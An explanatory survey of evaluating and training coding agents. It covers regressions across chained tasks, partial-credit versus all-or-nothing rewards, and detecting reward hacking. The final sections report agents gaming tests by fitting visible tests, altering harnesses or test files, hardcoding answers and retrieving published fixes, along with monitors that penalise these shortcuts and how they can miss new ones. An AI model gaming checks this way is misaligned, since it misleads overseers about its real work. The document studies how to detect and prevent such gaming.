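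Agents that passed more tasks generally broke fewer old tests, with one exception. GPT-5.4 passed five more tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, but broke old tests on 17 more. Its changes were also larger, with a median of 591 changed lines in successful attempts and 854 in failed ones, compared with 485 and 758. This would be consistent with a model that attempts more and disturbs more existing code. Each task was attempted only once, though, so the five-task gain could easily be due to chance, and some of the 17 may be too. The comparison shows that the success rate can improve while the regression rate worsens, so both are worth reporting.

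The tests an agent writes for a new feature don't detect damage to existing features. On 19 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed every test it had written for the new feature but still broke an old feature.

Longer work gives an agent more chances to break something. In BOBA-BENCH, agents broke a passing test in between 22.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 42.8% (Kimi K3) of attempts at a 20-request chain. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash each finished with every required test passing in about 51% of attempts, but Fable 5 broke something along the way in 40.5% of attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash in 30.1%. Agents repaired some of this damage before the last request. Whether such temporary damage matters depends on whether anyone uses the versions in between.

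Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model read the evidence for each of 4,787 failed requests and choose one of 17 causes. A regression was the most common cause of a chain's first failure for every agent, at 37% to 55%. These percentages are rough, because two language-model judges chose the same label for only 55% of a sample from an earlier round. The test results give the labels some support. In 1,403 of the failed requests (29%), a previously passing test stopped passing, which is close to the 28% that the judge labeled as regressions.

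Most of the broken code was the agent's own. The regressions the judge identified include 1,251 in which a previously passing test failed. In 1,111 of these, the broken tests belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, and in 126 they came only from the original project. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (Python wrappers that change how a function behaves) work together. It saw in the project's history that the latest commit had just added them and concluded that there was no older behavior to preserve. That commit was its own work on request 8, and its redesign of the decorators broke two of that request's tests.

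BOBA-BENCH starts a new conversation for every request and keeps its tests hidden, so the agent didn't remember writing the decorators and couldn't run the tests that covered them. A team that commits the tests for each finished request would give the agent a better chance of noticing when it breaks earlier work.

The FeatureArc results seem to contradict this, since Wang and colleagues call regression uncommon. They ran two sets of tests on the finished code, one for the complete feature and one for the behavior that existed before it. Among attempts in which the new behavior had passed its tests at every stage, 7.3% failed the tests for the complete feature. Among attempts whose complete feature worked, 3.3% had broken older behavior. Among all attempts, 11.1% failed the tests of older behavior.

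BOBA-BENCH's longer chains could explain most of the difference between the two studies. It recorded 1,403 regressions in 55,545 requests, a rate of 2.5%. If each request carries that risk independently, about 40% of 20-request chains will have at least one regression. FeatureArc features average 3.6 stages, or 2.6 extensions after the first stage, so the same risk per extension would cause regressions in about 6% of features. The studies also count regressions differently, because FeatureArc checks only the final code and so misses any that the agent later repaired. Its 3.3% rate covers only attempts whose feature works throughout. Those attempts probably come from easier tasks and more careful work, so the rate is likely to understate the risk in an average attempt.

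Asking an agent to repair its work can cause new damage. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them try once more, the share of chains that ended with every required test passing rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The share with at least one regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the regression tests after any repair step.

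### Telling new damage from an old fault

On a single task, the agent starts from the developers' code, and the regression list includes only tests that this code passes. In a chain of tasks, the agent builds on its own earlier code, which may already have faults. If an old test then fails, the latest change may have broken something, or the behavior may never have worked.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much rerunning earlier tests can affect a score. Its 36 problems are split into 196 steps called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it at each checkpoint, and the program must still pass every test from earlier checkpoints. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, first in Python files and later in several other languages. If the first version mishandles one text encoding and the agent never fixes it, every later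 checkpoint fails, even if the new work is good.

The benchmark therefore also scores each checkpoint "in isolation", leaving out the tests from earlier checkpoints. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule and 28.1% in isolation. So in nearly half the cases where it met all the new requirements, at least one older test failed. The isolated score can also separate agents that tie under the strict rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both passed 9.7% of checkpoints under that rule, but 20.9% and 13.8%, respectively, in isolation. However, an agent could break every earlier feature and still get a perfect isolated score for the new one.

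Neither score can be used to tell when the older test began to fail. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with web applications that an agent extends over ten requests. After each follow-up request, a second AI agent opens the application in a browser and runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. The paper notes that the repeated test can fail because of a regression or because the agent never built something, and that it can pass because the agent has since repaired what was broken.

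BOBA-BENCH's grader tracks each test's history by running it on both the code the agent received and the code it submitted. A test that passes on the received code but fails on the submitted code indicates a regression, which the grader attributes to the current request. A test that fails on both indicates an older fault, and one that passes only on the submitted code indicates a repair. This doubles the number of test runs, unless the grader saves the results from the end of the previous request.

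The comparison is only as reliable as the verdicts. If a browser agent wrongly failed 5% of working features, about 5% of previously passing tests would look like regressions even if the coding agent had broken nothing. A language model acting as the tester needs repeated runs on unchanged code, just as an ordinary test suite does.

Test histories show which step caused each failure, but an old fault can also make the next request harder. In FeatureArc, agents passed the tests of new behavior in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Part of that gap exists because hard stages tend to come together. To test the effect of the old faults, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on the developers' correct code. Failure rates were 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on the agents' own faulty code, though the smallest difference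 could be due to chance. An isolated score therefore still partly reflects earlier mistakes, and measuring skill at one step alone requires starting that step from correct code.

### Regression tests as a reward

The surest way for an agent to keep the old tests passing is to change nothing. Suppose training gave a reward of 1 to each attempt with no regressions and 0 to the others. In the invented example, A, C, D, E, F and G would each get an advantage of +0.58, and B and H would get −1.73. Training would reinforce F's empty change as strongly as A's complete fix and strongly discourage B, which solved the reported problem. Requiring attempts to pass the target tests as well removes the reward for F. A team that wants a graded reward can at least take the number of tests that pass after the change and subtract the number that pass on unchanged code, which gives A +10, F 0 and H −9. This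 removes the reward for doing nothing, but C still scores higher than B (+9 versus +7), so the weighting problem remains.

Regression tests protect only the behavior they test, so an agent can earn full reward while breaking everything else. The PatchDiff study showed the value of running a project's full test suite, but a suite from the start of a project doesn't cover features that the agent has added since. Most of the regressions in BOBA-BENCH were in such features, so graders should add the target tests for each finished request to the regression list for the next. Randomized tests like Scorch's also cover inputs that nobody wrote down. If a project has no randomized tests, a grader can generate inputs, run the old and new code on them and flag any difference in output. Someone then has to sort the differences into regressions and intended changes.

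An agent sometimes loses reward for changing old code for a good reason. Removing the tests that the developers' own change broke doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining tests may depend on how the developers wrote their version. After their first evaluations, Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. A second language-model judge, which could run the code, attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. An agent trained on such tests would learn to imitate the developers' design or to avoid redesigning anything.

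SlopCodeBench avoids much of this by testing programs only through typed commands or web requests, so the agent can reorganize the internal code freely. This approach suits a finished program better than a library, since other people's code may call a library's internal functions directly. For a library, the request should name the functions that have to keep working, and the regression list should cover them.

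In a chain of steps, a model may learn almost nothing if training rewards only a complete solution. No agent in SlopCodeBench solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish, so with that reward, every attempt in nearly every group would score zero. Rewarding each step separately, and counting a regression only at the step where it first appears, lets scores differ between attempts. A trainer can also start each step from correct code, so that an early mistake doesn't affect later steps.

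When training starts from correct code, the agent never practices finding its own mistakes, which current agents do badly. In FeatureArc, 525 attempts failed at least one stage, and only 14 of them ended with a working feature. So some training on whole chains seems worth keeping, even though its rewards are sparse.

Nukrai and colleagues offer a softer rule for scoring a whole chain. They imagine a user who stops asking for new features once any request scores below some tolerance, and they average the result over all tolerances from 0 to 1. With $R$ requests, where $a_r$ is the average test score on request $r$, this works out to

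$$\text{Grade} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \cdot \min(1, a_1, \dots, a_{r-1})$$

EvoWeb multiplies each request's score by the lowest score before it, then averages the results. Suppose four requests score 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 1. The grade is (1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.72. Their plain average is 0.85, and it would be 0.45 if the user left after the first imperfect result and the remaining requests counted as zero. An early fault reduces the credit for every later request, and a score of zero removes it entirely. The two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, reached 0.694 and 0.684.

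Under this formula, the grade doesn't depend on which tests failed, so a poor new feature and a broken old one lower it in the same way. Because only one of the five tests checks earlier work, an agent can break a good deal before the grade reflects it. Anyone using the grade as a training reward would still need the full regression list alongside it.

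## Choosing between an all-or-nothing reward and partial credit

With an all-or-nothing reward, an agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, about 66% of groups of eight will contain no success (0.95⁸). Researchers call this problem sparse reward. A common remedy is partial credit, which gives an attempt some reward for each test it passes.

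### What each reward reinforces

Suppose a task has $K$ required tests, and let $s_k$ be 1 if an attempt passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if $r = 1$ and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is $r$ itself.

For a repository task, the table below calculates the pass rate from only the 10 target tests, because including the 200 regression tests would give F a reward of 95.2% for changing nothing. The all-or-nothing reward still requires all 210 tests to pass.

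| Attempt | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Target pass rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +0.85 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 1.0 | +0.85 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.9 | +0.56 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.26 |
| E | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.93 |
| F | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −2.11 |
| G | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +0.85 |
| H | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.33 |

The mean pass rate is 0.71, so training with this reward reinforces B, C and D, which score above the mean but don't resolve the task. Their advantages add up to 1.67, almost as much as the 1.71 for A and G combined. But unlike the all-or-nothing reward, partial credit distinguishes between failures, giving F, which did nothing, a much lower advantage than C, which missed one test.

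That separation matters most when no attempt passes every test. Without A and G, the all-or-nothing reward would give each of the other six attempts an advantage of 0, while the pass-rate reward would give B +1.13, C +0.84 and D +0.54. Whenever pass rates differ within a group, at least one attempt is above the mean, so training reinforces at least one attempt even if all of them are wrong. This helps only if the attempts with higher pass rates are closer to a correct solution.

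A trainer can stop rewarding B by giving 0 to any attempt that breaks a regression test. B's advantage then falls to −1.18. But the group's mean falls too, which raises C's advantage to +0.89 and D's to +0.66. This rule therefore reinforces the incomplete fixes more strongly than before.

Partial credit has one advantage when the tests are faulty. If C is correct and fails only because one test is too strict, the pass-rate reward still reinforces it. But C would get the same reward if it failed that test because of a real bug, and the bug would be reinforced too. A faulty test is therefore a better reason to repair the test than to choose partial credit.

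Choosing between an all-or-nothing reward and partial credit makes little difference on many repository tasks. The median SWE-bench task has one target test, so its pass rate can only be 0 or 1. Partial credit makes a difference only when a task has several target tests that check different things.

### A controlled comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models with each reward and kept every other setting fixed. They trained on 3,521 programming-contest problems and tested on 403 more recent ones, all from the LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset collections. Each run lasted 768 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 786,000 attempts per run. Each training problem came up in about 14 updates.

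They calculated advantages in two ways, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the other attempts' mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Zhu and colleagues did. Neither method uses a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward.

| Base model | Method | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
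| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit didn't reliably improve the final models. Pass@1 differed by 0.3 points or less in three of the four comparisons and was 2.2 points lower with partial credit in the fourth. Pass@16, here the share of problems solved at least once in 16 samples, was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with partial credit in all four.

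Those losses are small enough that chance could explain them. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only after all-or-nothing training and 8 only after pass-rate training. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the rewards were equally good. Partial credit did worse in all four comparisons, but they use the same test problems, and Li and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs. The results are good evidence against a large gain from partial credit but only weak evidence of a loss.

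If partial credit helped a model learn problems it otherwise couldn't, a model trained on pass rate should solve many training problems that one trained on an all-or-nothing reward does not. Li and colleagues checked this for the DeepSeek model with GRPO. The two trained models both solved 2,650 of the 3,521 training problems and both failed 774, so they agreed on 97%. The other 97 problems, each solved by only one of the models, split almost evenly, 52 to 45.

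With GRPO, partial credit from the pass-rate reward made the DeepSeek model's pass@1 rise faster at first, but the all-or-nothing run later caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the difference.

For example, suppose four attempts pass 1 of 10 tests and the other four pass 2. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed every test and four had passed every test. RLOO gives them about −0.06 and +0.06, a tenth of what it would give in that case. GRPO therefore learns faster from small differences in pass rate, but it also gives them as much weight as the difference between failing and solving a problem.

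### Weighting the tests and switching rewards partway

A plain pass rate treats every test as equally informative, although easy tests reveal little about whether a program is correct. Xiaomi's MiMo model, as Li and colleagues describe it, learned from a reward that groups tests by difficulty and gives partial credit across parts of a problem. This amounts to a weighted pass rate:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

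If the one target test that C fails had a weight of 5 and the other nine a weight of 1 each, C's reward would fall from 0.9 to 9/14, or 0.64. MiMo's developers evaluated this reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training recipe, so MiMo's overall results don't show how much the weighting contributed.

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train the DeepSeek model with a similar reward. They estimated each test's difficulty from how often three other sets of sampled solutions passed it, sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, and gave the hard ones more weight. The trained model scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, slightly lower than when the reward was the plain pass rate. Key details of MiMo's reward aren't public, so this result is stronger evidence against the general idea than against MiMo's version.

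Another run used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It scored 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Its final pass@16 was 2.2 points higher than with the pass-rate reward throughout. The early phase sped up the start of training and did no lasting harm, but it didn't lead to a better final model than the all-or-nothing reward alone.

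### Why more signal didn't produce better models

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that a program usually passes all its tests or fails them all, which would make the two rewards nearly identical. Of the groups in which rewards differed, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates. Within those groups, 47.2% of attempts passed some tests and failed others.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the extra signal pushed the model toward correct programs. They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and collected problems on which none of its 16 attempts passed. For 392 of these, DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, found a solution that passed every test. They applied one small update based on the group's pass-rate advantages and measured how much more likely the model became to write DeepSeek-R1's solution.

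For most problems, the probability of the correct solution hardly changed. Adding a reworded copy of that solution to the group, with a reward of 1, raised the probability noticeably more under either reward scheme. Part of that difference is built into the test, because training on a reworded program makes the original more likely. An update could also have made some other correct solution more likely without affecting this one. Still, we would expect a near-zero change if partial credit gave little useful direction before the first success.

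When Li and colleagues updated the model on one attempt at a time, some attempts in many of the 20 groups they plotted made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely. These effects partly canceled out, which is why the total change was so small.

DeepSeek-R1 then compared each failed attempt with the correct solution. An attempt counted as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small repair could plausibly fix it. It counted as harmful if it used a different main algorithm, relied on a shortcut fitted to the tests, or was too slow.

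One problem asks for the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12345. A brute-force attempt used division on enormous numbers and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt took the right approach but had a logic error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward reinforced the brute-force attempt and discouraged the other.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful attempts. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), a harmful attempt had a higher pass rate than every helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage and at least one helpful attempt had a negative one.

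The first figure is fairly robust, staying between 28.8% and 37.4% with other prompts and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The second ranged from 21.5% to 57.4%, with the published figure at the top, and never exceeded 26.6% with GPT-5.4. The pass rate also ranked a helpful attempt first or tied in most of the 318 problems. The pass rate gives some information about progress, but it is wrong too often to be a good guide.

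This analysis explains why partial credit might not help when every attempt in a group fails. It doesn't explain why pass@16 might be lower with partial credit, because the model learns nothing from those groups under the all-or-nothing reward either. If pass@16 really is lower, the cause could be groups with both passes and failures, where partial credit divides the reinforcement between passing and failing attempts, as it does between A and B in the invented example.

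Li and colleagues tested models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and only on Python contest problems. They didn't test a method with a critic or tune the training settings separately for each reward. An agent that edits a repository over many steps might respond differently.

### A reward that favors the last tests

Partial credit did help in Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, a study that trained small models to solve contest problems and revise their own solutions. The grader runs the tests in a fixed order. If an attempt passes $k$ of the $K$ tests before its first failure, its reward is

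$$R = \left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^2$$

Squaring the fraction of tests passed makes the last tests worth the most. With 10 tests, passing the first raises the reward from 0 to 0.01, while passing the last raises it from 0.81 to 1. Fu and colleagues wanted a signal from problems that the model couldn't yet solve, without encouraging programs that handle only the early tests.

If all the target-test failures in the invented example came at the end of the suite, the squared reward would lower D's advantage from +0.26 to +0.05 and C's from +0.56 to +0.50. A, B and G would each get +1.01. The squared reward discourages attempts far from complete but still reinforces near misses.

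Its value depends on the order of the tests. If C failed only the last test, it would get 0.81, but the same code would get 0 if that test came first. Scoring by order makes sense if later tests are harder, as they often are in contests, but in a repository the order may just follow file names.

Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen3-4B-2507, using the same training data for each. The linear reward is $k/K$ without the square. The first two result columns show single-attempt success on LiveCodeBench problems from two periods. The last two show success when the model could revise each solution for up to 16 rounds.

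| Training reward | Older problems | Newer problems | Older, with revision | Newer, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

On single attempts, the squared reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by about 6 points. The linear reward accounts for 4.0 to 4.5 of those points, so most of the gain came from partial credit and the rest from squaring. When the models could revise their attempts, the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward did slightly worse than the untrained model.

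This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that successes were rarer in Fu and colleagues' groups. They used 8 attempts per group instead of 16, which raises the share of groups with no success from 44% to 66% for a task with a 5% success rate. Nearly half of their training prompts also included an earlier solution by the model, usually a wrong one, and they note that models rarely correct a failed solution without being shown the error. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since partial credit lowered pass@1 for Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' study and raised it for a later version of the same model in Fu and colleagues' study.

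Stopping at the first failure may help too. A program that fails an early test but passes most of the others has a high pass rate, yet it gets almost no reward under Fu and colleagues' method. The all-or-nothing run may also have needed more training. Longer runs with each of the three rewards, at group sizes of 8 and 16, would show how much of the gain remains.

Results from complete training systems are harder to interpret. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, sees one failing test and tries again. The researchers recorded such sequences in advance, cut them off after various turns and trained the model to write the next program, with a reward between 0 and 1 based on the share of hidden tests passed. This training raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 22.7% to 31.7% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 38.5% for another. *COBALT* doesn't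 compare this reward with an all-or-nothing one, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from partial credit.

COBALT also avoids much of the sparse-reward problem through its choice of data. Chen and colleagues kept only sequences in which at least one program passed every test. They also grouped their evaluation problems by how often the model that produced the sequences had solved them within three turns. Training raised success by 27 points on problems that model had solved 25% to 50% of the time, but by only 6 points on those it had solved less often. So problems the model rarely solved stayed hard even with graded rewards, though some may have been too hard for any method to help much.

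### Making the reward easier by leaving tests out

A trainer can also make success more common by requiring programs to pass fewer tests. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with all-or-nothing rewards that counted only tests with inputs below a certain length. The limit ranged from 100 to 1,000,000, and one reward used every test. A slow program can pass tests with short inputs, but long inputs require an efficient algorithm. The researchers evaluated every model on the full test suites.

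On hard problems, models trained with different limits solved nearly the same share by the end of training but failed in different ways. Models trained on short inputs more often ran out of time or memory, while models trained on every test more often gave wrong answers. The pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model whether it answered directly, ran code between steps or worked in a terminal with access to files. A 7-billion-parameter model also showed it on medium problems, which suggests that the trade-off appears when problems are near the edge of a model's ability.

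A timeout can hide a wrong answer, so Zheng and colleagues reran the programs that had hit a limit, with 100 times as long to run. Between 16% and 40% of these programs passed every test. The trade-off remained after the researchers relabeled the ones that turned out to be wrong.

One of their problems asks where horizontal bars come to rest after falling through a grid. The model trained on short inputs first tried an efficient method. When that method gave the wrong answer, the model wrote a step-by-step simulation, and all five of its attempts passed. The model trained on every test kept adjusting the efficient method and failed all five times. This example shows that a slow method sometimes works when an efficient one fails, although Li and colleagues' judge counts slow programs as harmful.

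The overall solve rate also doesn't show which problems the model solves. Zheng and colleagues blended the weights of a model trained on short inputs with those of a model trained on every test, in various proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either model. The solve rate stayed nearly flat over a wide range, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solved at some proportions and not at others. Two rewards can therefore produce similar scores but train models that behave differently, so it helps to compare the solved problems and types of failure as well as the totals.

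### When to use partial credit and when to stop

Partial credit is most likely to speed up learning early in training, when many groups contain no success, on tasks with several tests that check different things. Its effect is stronger with GRPO than with RLOO. Before using it, a trainer can read the failed attempts with the highest pass rates on a few dozen tasks. The pass rate is a useful guide if most of these attempts need only a small repair, but it will mislead the model if many of them hard-code expected outputs or use a method that can't work.

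Li and colleagues' probe suggests that a model learns more from one correct attempt in a group than from careful grading of the failures. Doubling the group size makes a success more likely, but it also doubles the compute, and at a 1% success rate 85% of groups of 16 would still contain no correct attempt. Easier tasks produce successes with less compute.

Another option is to train the model to repair its own failed programs. When Fu and colleagues added prompts built from the model's earlier solutions, single-attempt scores rose by about 3.5 points with the squared reward unchanged. Zheng and colleagues compared a similar method with using the same extra computation for more attempts at the original problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model answering directly, success at repairing failed programs on hard problems rose from 14.2% to 17.9%, but success on new hard problems barely changed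 (30.8% and 30.9%). Zheng and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

Once training with partial credit begins, the trainer should keep recording the share of attempts that pass every required test. If E improves from passing 4 target tests to 8 and H from 6 to 9, the group's mean pass rate rises from 0.71 to 0.80, but the agent still resolves the task in only 2 of 8 attempts. If the pass rate keeps rising across many tasks while the share of complete successes stays flat, the model is learning to collect partial credit.

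The share of groups with no complete solution is a second indicator, because partial credit provides the only signal in those groups. As such groups become rare, partial credit mostly shifts reinforcement from complete solutions to incomplete ones, so there is less reason to keep it.

The most direct way to check whether partial credit still helps is to copy the model partway through training and continue one copy with each reward, using the same tasks and amount of computation. The trainer compares how often each copy fully solves tasks outside the training set, both on the first attempt and within several attempts. If the copy with the all-or-nothing reward does as well or better, partial credit has stopped helping. The comparison should run for a few hundred updates, because the copy with partial credit can lead early and lose that lead later.

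## Detecting attempts that pass without doing the task

Suppose the agent in attempt G of the invented example found the developers' published fix online and copied it. G would pass all 210 tests and get the same advantage as A, +1.73. Better tests wouldn't help, because the copied code is correct. To tell G from A, the grader needs to know how the agent produced its code.

### Accidents and shortcuts

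Most of the false positives described so far were honest mistakes that the tests missed. In reward hacking, the agent passes the tests without doing the task. It may write code that gives the right answers only on the tests it can see. It may alter the tests, or the harness that runs them, so that wrong code passes. Or it may retrieve the published fix from the internet or from a copy of the project's history that includes later changes.

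Hidden tests catch most code that fits only the visible tests. Cuadron and Gupta restored the saved test files before grading, which undoes any changes the agent made to them. Neither method detects a fix that the agent retrieved, so the evaluator has to block access to the fix or record what the agent looked up.

Unlike a single bug, a shortcut may work on hundreds of unrelated tasks, so reinforcing it on one task during training can make it more common on all of them.

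### How often shortcuts go with a pass

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team ran an automated review of one model's attempts at its training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. One attempt can show several of the behaviors below.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
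| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Making choices based on how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for outside information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two kinds of outside lookup were associated with above-average pass rates. Attempts that retrieved the fix made up about 5% of all passes. If they had passed only as often as the other attempts, the overall pass rate would have been 59.4% instead of 60.0%. That error is small for a measurement, but in training, attempts that retrieve the fix would get positive advantages more often because they pass more often, which would tend to make retrieval more common.

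Agents may alter the harness mostly on tasks they are already failing, so the table doesn't show that altering it makes them less likely to pass. The labels are also broad. One attempt in the "altering tests" group had added a new test file, possibly just to reproduce the bug, so the 30% in the first group can't be read as the share of attempts that cheated.

### A monitor that lowers the reward

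The Qwen team then added a monitor to the training of a similar model. It records the agent's commands, network use, searches of the project's history, the files it opens and edits, and the final change. When the record matches a listed pattern of suspicious behavior, the monitor applies a token-level penalty. This could let training discourage looking up the fix more strongly than the agent's other steps.

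The list has to grow because a model finds new shortcuts during training. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring shortcut to the list. The list also needs to cover more than retrieving answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked rather than by stealing answer keys.

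The Qwen team compared the model with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A "hacked" pass is one that triggered the monitor, and all other passes are "clean". The last column adds the two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
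| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the raw pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks. The training curves show that without the monitor, the raw pass rate held up late in training while the clean rate fell sharply, so the raw rate did not reveal the decline. With the monitor, the clean rate stayed high.

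The simplest explanation for the 20-point rise in clean passes is that the monitored model went back to attempting tasks whose solutions it would otherwise have looked up. The rise doesn't mean the model became that much better at programming. Of the attempts made without the monitor, 37.8% would have triggered it, and the clean rate counts all of those as failures, including any that the agent could have solved honestly. Excluding attempts that triggered or would have triggered the monitor, the pass rate was about 65% without it and 61% with it, though these groups may contain different tasks, since agents may look for shortcuts when a task is hard.

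The same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and measured the clean rate. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize, passes that used it would count as clean, so the true clean rate could be lower than 60.53%. The fall in all passes from 68.8% to 61.1% is somewhat reassuring, because the total should have stayed about the same if the model had switched to equally effective shortcuts that the monitor misses. A better check would use a second detector that played no part in training, or rerun the tasks with the network off.

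### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares several ways of detecting reward hacking in a setup that deliberately makes hacking easy. For each of 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Gabor and colleagues gave the agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, some of the tests and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agent.

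Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table compares these nine problems with the other 145. A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by computing the answer for small inputs and always returning 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider such solutions undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking.

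| Agent | Hardcoded answers, sound tests (of 145) | Heuristic solutions, sound tests (of 145) | Hardcoded answers, faulty tests (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The models are from 2025, and nine problems are too few to rank them, but faulty tests had a large effect. The agents hardcoded answers in about 1% of attempts on problems with sound tests and in a third of attempts on problems with faulty ones.

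Hidden tests are inexpensive and don't depend on anyone's judgment. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were hacks and three were heuristics, but four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Hidden tests also miss some bad solutions. Three heuristic solutions passed them all on problems with sound tests, as did three hacks on problems with faulty tests. An evaluator who checks only passing attempts will miss other hacks, because Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests.

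A file check compares the test files before and after the attempt. It detects every change but doesn't show why the agent made it. On five problems, Gemini deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently because it had learned in training to clean up after itself. The check also misses hardcoded answers, since those are in the solution file.

A model judge reads the problem and the submitted code and decides whether the code is a real solution. On the Codex and Claude Code solutions, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 solutions. Most of these errors came from the problems with faulty tests, where people could also disagree about the right label. With only 12 hacks in the sample, the miss rate is very uncertain. It may also be too low, because people reviewed few solutions that no method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed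 would count as legitimate.

Changes to a large repository are harder to judge than short contest programs. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a study that gave agents tasks with deliberately wrong tests and found judges substantially less accurate on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems. They also report that a judge used by METR, an organization that tests AI models, missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts on longer and more complex tasks.

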